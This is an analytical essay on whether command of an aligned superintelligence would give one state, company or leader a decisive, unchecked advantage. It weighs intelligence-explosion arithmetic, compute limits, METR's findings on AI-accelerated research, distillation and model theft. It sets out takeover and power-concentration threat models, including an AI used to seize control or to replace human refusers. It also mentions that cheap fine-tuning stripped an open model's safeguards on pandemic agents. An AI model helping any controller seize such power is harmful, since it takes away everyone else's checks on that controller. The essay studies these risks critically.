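# Would command of an aligned superintelligence give its controller an unchecked, decisive advantage?

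## The claim and its role in the case for a permanent ban

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research, strategy and persuasion. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. Several large companies are trying to build superintelligence. Most of the public argument over whether they should is about the risk that people would lose control of it. A smaller body of writing considers what would happen if it obeyed the people in control. Some people oppose building it even then, because they think whoever commanded it could dominate everyone else.

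### Terms

An aligned system reliably does what its controller intends. The controller is the person, company or government whose instructions the system follows. The term doesn't imply that the controller's aims are good, so a superintelligence that helped a dictator find and jail every dissident would still be aligned with the dictator.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Domination requires more than the power to destroy, since a terrorist group with an engineered plague might kill most of humanity and still be unable to govern anyone. The advantage also depends on what everybody else has. The EA Forum's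 *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

A holder of such an advantage could use it to set up a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom saw attractions in a good singleton, which could end arms races, but he worried that a bad one would be harder to escape or correct than a bad state. When a single state goes bad, some of its people can leave, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better ideas can filter in from abroad. None of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton,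 because nothing would exist outside it, and good enough surveillance might make it permanent.

Bostrom separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to do it. Govind Pimpale combines them in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, counting an advantage as decisive only if its holder has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to halt everyone else's progress towards stronger technology while continuing its own. By this definition, a weapon that killed 99 percent of humanity might be decisive for a terrorist group but useless to a democracy. Bostrom's separation works better for judging whether to build superintelligence, because what a controller could do and what would hold the controller back are different questions.

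An advantage is "decisive" if the controller could defeat all rivals, and "unchecked" if nobody effectively restrains the controller, whether rival states, competing firms, the controller's own government and staff, or the AI itself by refusing. An actor could have one without the other. Pimpale recalls that from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and that several hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war on the Soviet Union. The idea never got past a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower said of such a war, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Historians can dispute whether the American monopoly was decisive, but the restraint came from within the US government rather than from a Soviet deterrent. Conversely, a ruler with a nuclear arsenal and an obedient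 AI police force could be beyond the power of any court, and foreign powers would not dare to intervene, yet the ruler might still be unable to conquer anybody.

### The argument for never building it

Set out in steps, the argument for a permanent ban on even an aligned superintelligence runs as follows.

1. Alignment makes a superintelligence obey someone, and that someone is a particular person, company or government.
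2. An obedient superintelligence would let its controller defeat every rival.
3. Nobody at home could restrain the controller either.
4. No one is fit to hold such power indefinitely. A benevolent controller may change, or have a worse successor.
5. No later discovery or institution would make the power safe to hold.
6. So nobody should ever build it.

The claim that command of superintelligence brings an unchecked, decisive advantage consists of premises 2 and 3. Premise 5 is the reason for making the ban permanent. Engineers might one day solve misalignment, but the danger from an obedient system would last as long as the system existed and had someone to obey.

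These premises seldom appear together under one name. *Intent alignment without moral alignment*, a 2025 essay on the EA Forum, states the worry about obedient systems most plainly. It argues that even a perfectly obedient AI "is far too much power for any one actor or group", because people want incompatible things and a tool settles such conflicts in favour of whoever holds it. A child who gets her way with a foam sword does little harm, whereas Harry Truman's atomic bombs did what he intended and killed roughly 200,000 people. The stronger the tool, the more harm a small moral error in its owner's goals will do. The essay argues that having several obedient systems in different hands would not make them safe. It calls for an immediate global moratorium, but only until people have "solved" moral philosophy and know what goals to give the machine.

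Connor Leahy, who campaigns for a ban, wrote in *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (2026) that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence alone is "directly and openly threatening the world with violent conquest". He, too, leaves open the possibility of building it eventually, because he treats a strongly enforced global ban as the precondition for starting a safe project.

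The demand for permanence comes mostly from people whose main fear is loss of control. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and the company's president said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). According to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026), the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence but only pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

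The announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is mostly about companies losing control of their models. But Sanders also objects there to who holds the power, saying that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The bill's definition, as described in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any AI capable enough to bring about "the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by toppling the American government. That definition would cover a system that could do this on its owner's orders as well as one that might rebel.

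Other campaigners rely more fully on the claim that superintelligence can't be controlled. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently because, it argues, no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues for a treaty because there is no technical way to keep control. If alignment worked, this argument would lose most of its force. The physicist Anthony Aguirre is nearer the middle. His *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) says "Not now, perhaps not ever." It lists the concentration of power in private hands as one of ten risks and discusses loss of control most fully. Aguirre would let humanity build such systems later if it judged them safe, preferably with a proof.

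The best-known call for prohibition is conditional. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want a prohibition that lasts until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. A controllable superintelligence would satisfy the scientific condition, but it would also raise the worry about a dominant controller. Only the need for public consent would then keep the prohibition in place, and a public might well consent if it expected its own government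 to control the superintelligence.

Supporters of a "not yet" position can also take concentrated power seriously. *First look* (Axios, 2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, to delay superintelligence until 2040 and meanwhile spread power across more companies and countries. In effect, the group rejects premise 5, because it thinks the world can get ready.

### Nielsen's argument about power itself

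The scientist Michael Nielsen has made a fuller case that alignment is the wrong focus. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he wrote, "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred."

He begins with the double use of knowledge. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and it also led to nuclear weapons; Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits alone. A machine that understood nature far better than people do would come upon dangerous truths lying next to useful ones. Some might be what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies so cheap and easy to make that a small group could end civilisation with them. (Bostrom's name for the idea that such recipes exist is the vulnerable world hypothesis.)

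Nielsen doubts that alignment would keep the recipes secret for long, even though an aligned system could refuse to hand them out. "Understand reality" is a clear target for a developer, whereas safeguards depend on agreement about what an AI should refuse, and armies and open-source groups will set different limits from consumer companies. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen therefore expects that, even if alignment research succeeds, either a single organisation with aligned superintelligence "rises to totalitarian dominance", or other parties build their own systems and their intentions conflict.

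The claim about a decisive, unchecked advantage describes totalitarian dominance by one organisation. Conflict among many holders is another danger, which grows as the technology spreads. Evidence that rivals catch up quickly therefore counts against the domination claim, but it leaves Nielsen's broader worry in place or even strengthens it.

A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *ASI existential risk* objected that defensive technology and better institutions only buy time, while an aligned superintelligence could provide a stable long-term solution. This is close to Bostrom's case for a good singleton and has the same gap, because the solution is only as good as whoever directs the superintelligence. Nielsen himself raises an objection that seems harder to me.

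Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day command a thousand times as much destructive power would have predicted ruin, but societies developed the rule of law and the separation of powers instead. He answers that governance may not improve fast enough this time. He does not conclude from this that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but recommends strengthening governance and defences outside the AI companies.

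### A chain of six steps

Many people who want to win the race to superintelligence believe the domination claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine and quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought it quite possible that the controller of a superintelligence could "seize control from pre-superintelligence forces". A supporter of a permanent ban can therefore share a factual premise with someone who wants the United States to build superintelligence first, while disagreeing about whether anyone should have that power.

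The claim compresses six steps, and all of them have to hold:

1. A lead in calendar time becomes a large gap in ability.
2. The gap outlasts copying, theft and independent discovery.
3. The leader turns superior AI into economic strength.
4. The leader turns it into military strength that can defeat every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.
5. Rivals fail to act in time.
6. No one at home restrains the controller.

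Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, doubted the early steps because new technologies usually spread. A small group with an invention tends to sell or lease it, and the rest of the world then does further research faster than the group can. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a project spending $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase. One commenter replied that conquest requires overpowering the world's armies, which is easier than outproducing its whole economy. Grace also cautioned that AI could surpass the joint efforts of all humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if its many copies worked for different owners.

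Someone could think each of the six steps is likely to hold and still think the whole claim is unlikely. If each step has a 70 percent chance of holding and the steps are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 percent.

That calculation is wrong if a single cause affects several steps. The most obvious such cause is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further. Pimpale reasons that an explosion lasting hours to weeks would put the first project far ahead of all others, with access to technology otherwise decades away, while one lasting months to years could let several projects advance together. A very fast explosion would also leave foreign governments and domestic courts little time to react. Suppose a very fast explosion has a 50 percent chance of happening, and each step has a 90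 percent chance of holding if it happens and a 50 percent chance if it does not. Each step still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is now 27 percent, almost all of it from the fast case.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the overall probability. A gap that makes the first step likely may make the fifth unlikely, because rivals who can see the gap have a reason to sabotage the leader early.

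Multiplying also misleads where one route can replace another. A country that far outproduced all others might buy or coerce their submission without any new superweapon, and a country that had disarmed its rivals would not need the larger economy first. If either economic or military strength is enough, and each has a 70 percent chance, then the chance that at least one succeeds is 91 percent. The total for independent steps rises from 12 to 22 percent, and with the even chance of a fast explosion it reaches about 35 percent. Pimpale lists several more routes that might each suffice, including drone swarms, cyberweapons and the capture of industry. But one obstacle, such as missile submarines that survive a first attack, could defeat most of them, so a long list helps the leader less than it appears to.

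### States, companies and individual leaders

The odds of each step also depend on who the controller is. Bostrom's book distinguishes the group that builds a system from the possibly much smaller group that controls it.

A state starts with armed forces, territory and the power to tax. It can also use its strength openly, which might make others back down without fighting. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work when everyone knows about them, such as a nuclear arsenal, from those that work only while secret, and thinks that usually only states can hold the first kind. A state's hardest obstacles are nuclear-armed rivals abroad. A democracy could in principle hold a decisive advantage and still be checked at home by working courts and by voters able to dismiss the government.

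A company's first obstacle would be its own government, before any foreign one. Bostrom expected that authorities who saw an intelligence explosion coming would want to monitor the project or take it over, although they might overlook a small project that hid from the start. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing the world's resources with impunity. A company could not deter anyone with a weapon it kept secret, so it would have to use it. A company that makes its money by selling access to its AI loses part of its advantage with every sale.

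The sixth step matters most for an individual leader. A president, chief executive or well-placed insider would need the system to obey them personally, even against the wishes of their institution or board. Grace remarked that the United States might have dominated the world with its early atomic bombs, but that any small group inside the effort would have found it hard to do the same. Building and dropping the bombs took thousands of people, many of whom could have refused. Obedient machines could do much of that work, and Bostrom listed AI solutions to loyalty problems among the things that could widen a leading project's advantage. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee who controlled the system for a few hours, or a military coup that controlled it for a few days, could gain a decisive advantage. A head of government would start with an army and with people used to obeying the office,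 while the employee would have neither and would depend entirely on secrecy and speed.

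## How a lead of months could become a large gap in ability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another on capability for the past couple of years, as Cotra observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are fairly interchangeable. A lead of a few months currently gives no company command over anyone else. The first step of the domination claim holds only if the same lead comes to give a much larger advantage than it does now, and the usual reason for expecting that is an intelligence explosion.

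### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the current version of this idea, a company builds AI that can do everything its own researchers do, then runs many copies to look for better algorithms. Those algorithms let the same chips run more copies, or cleverer ones, which find the next improvement faster than the last. The speed of human researchers no longer limits progress.

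*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the case in which the stock of chips stays fixed. A feedback loop in which AI improves AI could not run very fast if it had to wait for better chips to be designed and manufactured, but it might if it needed only better software.

Software progress raises effective compute, which is how much computing power the old methods would have needed to get the same result. If a new training method halves the computing power needed to reach some level of performance, effective compute doubles with no new chips. Buying chips also raises effective compute, which equals the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months.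 Another estimate is that the cost of running a model of fixed quality has halved every 3.6 months since late 2021. The first figure leaves out improvements that developers add after training, and the second includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling of efficiency roughly every six months.

Full automation could shorten the doubling time a good deal. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a frontier model probably has enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years it could have enough for many millions. As a ballpark figure, Eth and Davidson guess that a workforce of this size would cut the doubling time to a month or two, but they allow that the first automated researchers might be very inefficient. If an AI had to think for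 thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They would do more as their efficiency improved.

### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles

A burst of fast progress might still peter out, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI worker that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two workers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two workers need three months for the first of these, and four workers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. Two workers finish the three papers for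 the second doubling in a month and a half, the following doubling takes less time still, and in theory the model reaches infinite progress after eight months.

Which of the two cases occurs depends on how fast research gets harder compared with how fast the workforce grows. Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

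Even progress that eventually fizzles could be fast at first. If the first doubling takes a month, then with an r of 0.7 the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still improves the software about thirtyfold within a year. With an r of 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the doublings keep getting shorter until something stops the process.

The evidence on r is thin. The best data are for computer vision, where the research group Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for neighbouring fields run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. These estimates use the number of published authors as a proxy for research effort, and they mostly measure efficiency, so they miss most of the value of new capabilities. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards for the omissions and give a best guess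 of about 1, which is the tipping point, to 4, "though with high uncertainty". *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the EA Forum, finds the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but calls the data weak and the models misspecified.

The value of r must eventually fall, because there is a limit to how capable AI can become on a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think this limit is just above human level. They roughly estimate that the largest training runs of early 2025 used about a hundred times as many operations as a human brain performs between birth and productive adulthood, so there should be plenty of room for AI to learn more efficiently.

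### What a lead is worth

The gap between a leader and a follower three months behind is the progress the leader has made in those three months. If effective compute doubles at a steady rate, the leader has 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as much of it as the follower.

| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
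| 3 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A three-month lead gives the leader 1.4 times the follower's effective compute at Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace of software progress. If automation speeds up that progress so that effective compute doubles every month, the same three-month lead gives the leader 8 times the follower's effective compute.

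In an explosion, each doubling also takes less time than the last. Suppose that, in the two examples above, a follower with the same chips starts three months late and copies nothing. With r at 3, the leader's doubling times add up to about 81 days, even if the series goes on forever, so the leader would reach whatever limit ends the process before the follower had started. With r at 0.7, the leader is about five times ahead when the follower starts, but the leader's progress is already slowing. After ten months, the ratio between them is below two.

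The gap also closes if progress stops altogether, because the follower reaches the leader's level three months later. So even in the most explosive case, the leader has an enormous advantage for only about as long as its original lead, unless it uses that time to stop the follower.

An eightfold lead in effective compute also does not necessarily mean an eightfold lead in useful ability. Eth and Davidson estimate that the hardware used for the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. They estimate that software has added another fourfold a year, or sixteenfold counting new capabilities as well as efficiency. At those rates, an eightfold gap is six to nine months of progress. That is bigger than the gaps Cotra describes among the top companies, but people do not usually think of models six to nine months old as helpless against the newest ones.

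The leader could use the eightfold gap in effective compute to run eight times as many copies of the same model, or to train a better one. More copies would help with work that divides up easily but do little for a problem that none of them can solve. A better model would make no visible difference on some tasks, because the old model already did them well enough. On others, such as breaking into a well-defended network, a modest improvement might turn constant failure into regular success. Effective compute measures how far apart two developers are in AI progress, but someone still has to show that a lead of a given size is enough to win wars or markets.

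### Would close competitors separate?

In June 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that once AI enormously accelerates AI research, the same gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in capability. She sees "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than all its competitors'. Other AI systems might then be useless as a defence, and the public would have to rely on the company's own AI for protection against the company. Cotra adds that much depends on the speed of the takeoff. In the examples above, her conclusion follows when r is 3 but not when r is 0.7.

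In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion. He accepted Paul Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many competitors sharing in continuous growth. He still put the chance that one project could gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

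He began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships had arrived, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. So a lead of thirty years would have been enough for world conquest in the industrial era, though no country ever got that far ahead. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

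Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the objection that one project would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries therefore knows the most, even though the others together discover more. It also works slightly faster than each of them, so it adds private discoveries faster too.

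A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is 100 ideas ahead and its rival finds ten a month, so the lead is ten months. If general progress then speeds up tenfold, the rival finds 100 ideas a month and the lead shrinks to one month. The project would need a hoard of 1,000 ideas to stay ten months ahead.

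Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, while the gap in time stays at three seconds. But if 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks sharply. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. Kokotajlo now thinks that when most progress comes from such discoveries, holding a three-year lead through a fast transition is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. He withdrew his original argument, but he still thinks that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be able to dominate.

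The correction may go a little too far. A reader asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas, which still grows in the windy case. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". A bigger stock of unshared technology could well matter more in a war than the number of months a rival would need to reproduce it.

Cotra's argument still holds after the correction if the leader's acceleration comes mostly from its own AI. The leader and its followers are then like the two cars in still air, where the second car accelerates just as hard three seconds later and the distance between them still grows. Her argument fails to the extent that the methods behind the acceleration spread to the leader's competitors, through publication, theft or other means.

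The leader may also have more computing power than the follower. In Eth and Davidson's model, a follower with half the leader's chips runs half as many automated researchers and takes twice as long for each doubling, so it falls further behind in time as well as in ability. The real handicap would be smaller, because parallel researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. Still, a leader with more computing power as well as a head start can pull away even if r is not very high.

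### Computing power for experiments

All of this assumes that more researchers means more research, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Epoch AI and others measured the progress behind the estimates of r while computing power was growing quickly, so they may have credited researchers with gains that came from hardware. If the stock of chips stops growing, much of the software progress might stop too.

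How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experimenting. Suppose the two matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of each (a Cobb-Douglas production function). A hundred times as many researchers with the same experiments then produce ten times the output, and r has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson's range for r, 1 to 4, includes values above and below 2.

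They have several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every month. If these savings kept pace with the growth in the number of researchers, the threshold for r would drop back to 1. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of the computing power. A huge supply of careful researchers could catch bugs before an experiment began and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could also concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better ways of prompting a finished model.

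The weak point, which Eth and Davidson acknowledge in a footnote, is that useful experiments may have to grow along with the models. If a discovery about a small model tells researchers little about a frontier model, they have to test it near the frontier, and the computing power needed for those tests doesn't fall. The results in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) depend heavily on this. In its baseline model, computing power and researchers are good substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could go ahead. In a second model, which accounts for the growing demands of experiments at frontier scale, they are close to perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve very little without extra chips.

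Tasks that AI can't yet do could also hold up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that gets more AI labour out of each chip from progress that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. Running more copies of a model doesn't help with a task the model can't do. If AI took over 95 percent of the work, people could spend twenty times as much of their time on the remaining 5 percent. Research that needed every task in fixed proportion would then go at most twenty times faster, until AI learned to do the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that shortages of data and computing power for training could also slow progress.

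Training time can also limit how far a lead grows. If every new generation of models needs a three-month training run, a company three months ahead is only one generation ahead, however many researchers it has, although each generation might be a bigger jump than the last. Eth and Davidson expect developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs.

These objections bear on the domination claim because they give reasons to expect slower progress. If effective compute doubles every few months instead of every few days, a three-month lead won't become a very large gap in ability. But the objections don't show that progress will stay at its 2025 pace, and the pace had already risen by the end of 2026.

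### The speed-up inside the laboratories in 2026

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

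The estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear right answers, so it may be weak evidence about messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion.

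Anthropic had been more guarded in public. Its August report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that one of the leading indicators in the report's private version implied a factor of 1.97.

Doubling the overall pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, as Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculates. (She did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts.) Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as researchers' labour, so under the square-root assumption that labour must have become four to nine times as productive. After several months of faster progress, the remaining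 discoveries are also harder to make, which raises the figure to around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost from the company's internal models.

On Cotra's estimate, a tenfold boost to research labour has only doubled the pace of progress. Yet if researchers and experiments were perfect complements, as the most pessimistic view of computing power holds, AI assistance could not have sped up progress even this much unless the computing power for experiments had also grown unusually fast. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year.

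Other evidence suggests that AI hasn't yet taken over the hardest part of the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The best attempt by recent frontier models achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, so the result could be different with another. But it fits the account in the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026. The primer describes company projects in which AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test ideas of their own, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

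The loop is running, but people are still part of it. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an intelligence explosion, expect that to change soon. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that they now think a superhuman AI researcher will most likely arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's finding. It also reports that OpenAI has given a model its first "High" rating for self-improvement, which suggests that Anthropic's competitors are accelerating too.

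If the leader and the follower are accelerating at about the same rate, a three-month lead stays a three-month lead but covers more progress. When hardware and software efficiency were each growing fourfold a year, effective compute doubled about every three months, so a three-month lead meant a twofold gap. At double that pace, the same lead means a fourfold gap, or six months of progress at the old speed, which is still far from domination. At ten times the old pace, the gap would be about a thousandfold, and the follower would be the equivalent of two and a half years behind at the old speed.

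## How fast rivals copy or rediscover the leader's systems

Those figures are based on an assumed three-month lead. A follower that could copy every advance within a week would never be far behind, however fast both progressed, so the second step of the domination claim requires the leader to keep its discoveries and models to itself. Followers can make the same discoveries, read published research, hire the leader's staff, train on its models' answers, steal its models, or download models that somebody has released. The leader could close some of these channels immediately but has little control over others.

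### Discovery, publication and staff

A rival with good researchers and enough chips may independently find what the leader found. Two companies did this in October 2026 with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many results in theoretical computer science relied. It held that the work needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on 26 October. Anthropic posted one too, and its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model can't have taken the idea from OpenAI's paper, which came out ten days later. OpenAI may have had its proof before publishing it, so the dates don't show which company was ahead, but at least two companies had AI capable of the same major result by that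 month.

A company that rediscovers a method understands it and can build on it, but has to do the whole search itself. Secrecy doesn't stop rediscovery. The leader could slow it only by keeping chips or talented people away from the rival, or by attacking its laboratories.

Reading about a discovery takes much less work than making it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation becoming public. A paper on AI development gives rivals a method and the knowledge that it works, though often not the training data or the failed attempts, and never the chips. The leader can prevent this by not publishing, and Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" early in a fast transition. Rivals would still see what was possible whenever those companies sold a product.

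Researchers who change employers bring a sense of which methods work and which have failed. They can't easily take the models, and the new employer still needs chips. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that talent still moves between leading laboratories and between countries. The leader can pay people to stay or tell each of them less, but know-how is hard to confine. Kokotajlo notes that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise anyway. He expects an AI project to leak less than a whole economy did. He adds that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

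### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower sends a very large number of questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The follower acquires some of the leader's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. It doesn't learn how the leader produced them, and it can't copy a model it can't query.

People disagree about how much of a model's ability distillation transfers. According to a White House memorandum of 23 April, models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), who quotes the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thinks this was true until early 2026 but no longer always holds, citing the hacking abilities of GLM-5.1, a model from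 the Chinese company Z.ai.

According to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, three US security agencies acted against distillation in autumn 2026, Anthropic strengthened its defences, and OpenAI published its first report on its own countermeasures. For about two months Chinese companies released faster, cheaper models but no flagships, and some observers concluded that they had depended on copying. On 24 October the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm expected the gap between the best open-weight and closed models to fall from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot published the weights.

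佘 treats this as a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, but the evidence is weaker than that. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the new model on the same base as Kimi K3 and mainly added further training, so any abilities that K3 had picked up from American models would have carried over. (Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own architecture.) The episode does show that two months of stronger defences weren't enough to leave Chinese companies behind.

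A leader could end distillation by not selling access to its best model, but it would lose the income. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought a leading project could run for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. That is more plausible for a government project than for a company that pays for its chips by selling AI.

### Stolen and downloaded models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a copy of the weights is a copy of the model. Someone who steals them gets every ability the model had at the time of the theft, including any the leader had refused to sell. But the theft doesn't provide the chips to run many copies, people who know how to improve the model, or the leader's next model. If AI is progressing fast, the stolen copy would soon be out of date unless the thief improved it. A stolen model that could do AI research would be far more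 useful, because the thief could use it to continue from where the leader was, as fast as the thief's chips allowed.

Good enough security would prevent rivals from stealing the leader's systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, on which a company at the top level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a company is very unlikely to reach level four or five through quick fixes over a few months.

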